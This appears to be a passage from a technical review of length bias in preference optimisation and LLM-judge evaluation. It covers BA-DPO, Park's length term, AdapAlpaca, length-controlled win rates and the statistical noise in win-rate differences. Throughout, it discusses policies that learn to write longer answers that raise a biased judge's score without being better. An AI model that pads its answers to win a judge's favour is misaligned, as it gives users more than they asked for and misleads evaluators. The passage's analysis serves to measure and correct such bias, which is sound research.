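A policy can become wordier after training on human labels too. In the MultiPref experiment by Ferrara and colleagues, answers grew by 96 tokens (33%) for the half-billion-parameter Qwen model, 68 tokens (22%) for the eight-billion-parameter Llama model and 82 tokens for a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model. The policies could write at most 512 tokens per answer, so a higher limit might have revealed more growth. To measure what a reward model adds, a developer should therefore compare the policy trained on its labels with one trained on human labels, as well as with the starting model.

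The researchers' own method, bias-adjusted DPO (BA-DPO), tries to keep the annotators' liking for a chosen feature out of the policy. For length, the loss on one judgement is:

Loss = −log σ( m + θ · d )

Here m is the policy's implicit margin in favour of the chosen answer, and d is 1 if only the chosen answer counts as long, −1 if only the rejected one does, and 0 otherwise. The parameter θ represents how much the annotators like long answers, and training adjusts it together with the policy. When θ is positive, the added term works like Park's length term, and the policy learns less from pairs in which only the chosen answer is long. One version uses the same θ for all annotators, and another adds a separate deviation for each.

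The labels cannot determine the average θ, as explained earlier, so the result depends on how quickly θ and the policy learn. When Ferrara and colleagues quadrupled the policy's learning rate in a trial on the planted name preferences, the share of the shift that BA-DPO removed fell from 93% to 72% for gender and from 84% to 55% for race.

They use a measure called the held-out gap to check whether a policy has absorbed the bias. For pairs kept out of training, the policy's implicit rewards predict which answer people chose. The gap is the accuracy on pairs with markedly different lengths minus the accuracy on the other pairs. A policy that has learned to favour length will predict people's choices better where length differs. The table gives the average of three seeds, with the gap in percentage points and BA-DPO using one θ for everyone:

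| Method | Tokens, 0.5B | Gap, 0.5B | Tokens, 8B | Gap, 8B | Judge's score, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 289 | – | 310 | – | 4.85 |
| DPO with Park's length term | 311 | −4.0 | 317 | −3.8 | 5.73 |
| BA-DPO | 341 | 1.9 | 344 | 3.4 | 6.10 |
| DPO | 385 | 12.6 | 378 | 9.5 | 6.52 |
| SamPO | 421 | 8.8 | 383 | 6.1 | 6.70 |

BA-DPO removed about half of the growth and most of the gap. Park's length term, used at a quarter of its published strength, removed more of the growth but made the gap negative, which Ferrara and colleagues interpret as an inverted bias towards shorter answers. At full strength, the term cut the small model's answers to 138 tokens, and the model's implicit rewards matched only 29% of people's choices on pairs with markedly different lengths. Always picking the shorter answer would match about 27%, so the policy had learned little more than to prefer shorter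 answers.

A gap near zero isn't always an improvement. In an earlier set of runs with the small model, DPO predicted 64% of the choices where lengths differed markedly and 52% of the rest, so it had learned little besides length. BA-DPO predicted 53% and 52%. It narrowed the gap by losing accuracy where lengths differed, without gaining any on the rest, and some of the lost accuracy may have come from recognizing real quality. A positive gap can also be legitimate if much shorter answers are often obviously incomplete.

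### Evaluators that share the labeller's bias

A small Skywork reward model judged the answers in this experiment. Among the eight-billion-parameter policies, methods in the table with longer answers always scored higher, so the scores can't show whether BA-DPO scored lower because its answers were worse or just because they were shorter. This pattern didn't hold for the small policies, where SamPO's policy wrote the longest answers but scored below DPO's.

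If the labeller and the judge both score long answers too highly, training on the labels will raise the judge's score even if the answers get no better. Using an LLM as the judge doesn't remove this risk, as Shinoda and colleagues acknowledge about their own evaluation, and several judges can share a bias. Dubois and colleagues ranked five language models using GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large as judges, and all three gave the same order. But Mistral Large's win rate was 33% with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, 28% with Claude and 46% with Mistral Large itself. Judges that agree on the order of very different models may still disagree about two policies that are a few points apart.

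### Comparing answers of similar length

An early attempt to remove length from the evaluation matched the answers in advance. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, had GPT-4 write reference answers to the AlpacaEval instructions in five length bands, from under 200 words to between 800 and 1,000. Their benchmark, AdapAlpaca, compares each tested answer with the reference from the same band. They used it on Tülu 2, an open model family from 2023, before and after DPO:

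| Size | Words before DPO | Words after DPO | Win-rate gain, AlpacaEval | Win-rate gain, AdapAlpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 204 | 283 | 4.7 points | 3.2 points |
| 13B | 193 | 277 | 6.5 points | 5.1 points |
| 70B | 184 | 267 | 8.3 points | 7.0 points |

DPO's win-rate gains are about 1.4 points smaller on AdapAlpaca, where lengths match. Every model starts from a higher win rate there, so the difference in points understates how much the gains shrink. DPO multiplied the odds of winning by 2.3 to 2.7 on AlpacaEval, but only by 1.6 to 1.8 on AdapAlpaca. A 1.4-point difference could be chance for any one model, but the gain is smaller for all three. GPT-4 was both the judge and the source of the references, so its preferences unrelated to length still affect both sets of results.

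The length-controlled win rate aims at a similar comparison but adjusts for length after the judge's verdicts. Hu and colleagues compared it with human votes on GPT-4's answers under three prompts. The "enhanced" prompt asked for a detailed, relevant and logical answer:

| Prompt | Length-controlled win rate | Human votes, AlpacaEval | Human votes, AdapAlpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 35% | 11% | 30% |
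| Detailed | 54% | 62% | 56% |
| Enhanced | 49% | 67% | 59% |

They compare the adjusted rate with the AlpacaEval votes, which it misses by 7 to 24 points, and conclude that it is badly misaligned with people. The AdapAlpaca votes are a fairer standard, because the adjustment tries to estimate the result at equal length and the AlpacaEval votes compare answers of different lengths. The adjusted rate misses the AdapAlpaca votes by 6, 2 and 10 points. The largest of these errors is for the enhanced prompt, where the adjustment may have removed some real improvement along with the effect of length.

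The adjustment can also reward excessive brevity. When Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, the adjustment raised the win rate from 3.7% to 12.2%, despite a safeguard against such truncation. The adjustment doesn't correct for formatting, although a developer could add a term for bold text or lists to the regression.

The best length for an answer depends on what the user wants, so comparing answers of equal length isn't always right. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) therefore adds a word limit to each AlpacaEval prompt, and an answer that exceeds the limit automatically loses. One version of GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the limit on 49% of prompts and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 7%. If a policy exceeds more limits after training on the relabelled data, it is writing more than users asked for, even if a judge prefers the longer answers.

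### How large a difference has to be

If each of AlpacaEval's 805 verdicts counts as a win or a loss, the standard error of a win rate p is √( p(1 − p) / 805 ). Near 50% this is 1.76 percentage points, so the 95% interval is about ±3.5 points. Published standard errors are similar. *ConfPO* (2025) lists 1.5 to 1.7 points for tuned models, and *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) lists 1.3 points for a DPO policy with a win rate of 16.8%.

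For the difference between two policies, the interval would be about 4.9 points if they answered separate sets of prompts. Because they answer the same prompts, some of the error cancels:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that on many benchmarks the standard error of such a paired difference is about the same as that of a single model's score. If this also holds for win rates, two policies' win rates need to differ by about 3.5 points before chance is an unlikely explanation.

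Many published differences between labellers are smaller than that. In Shinoda and colleagues' experiment, Llama's length-controlled win rates with the three labellers ranged only from 37.5% to 40.6%. These results don't establish which labeller is best, although all three are clearly above the starting model's 26.1%. For Gemma, the largest gap between labellers is 3.7 points, which is borderline. Meng and colleagues saw gains of 7 to 11 points after switching to ArmoRM, which are well above the noise.

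The 3.5 points don't include all the noise in a comparison of labellers. *SGDPO* (2025) reports that AlpacaEval results varied notably when the judge reassessed identical answers. Training adds more variation. If win rates differ between seeds as much as Li's maths scores did, the interval for a difference between two labellers is about seven points either way with one run each, and about five with three runs each. The calculation for prompts is still needed when training is repeated, because policies from different seeds answer the same 805 prompts.

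*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends reporting the paired difference between models and its standard error. Averaging several answers to each prompt also helps. For HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that doing both reduces the smallest detectable difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4. Adding prompts improves precision more slowly, since an interval of ±2 points requires about 2,400 prompts. Changes in length are much easier to detect. In the MultiPref experiment, with 300 prompts and three seeds, the interval across seeds for average answer length after DPO was less than ±5 tokens for the Qwen and Llama models, far smaller than the increase in length.
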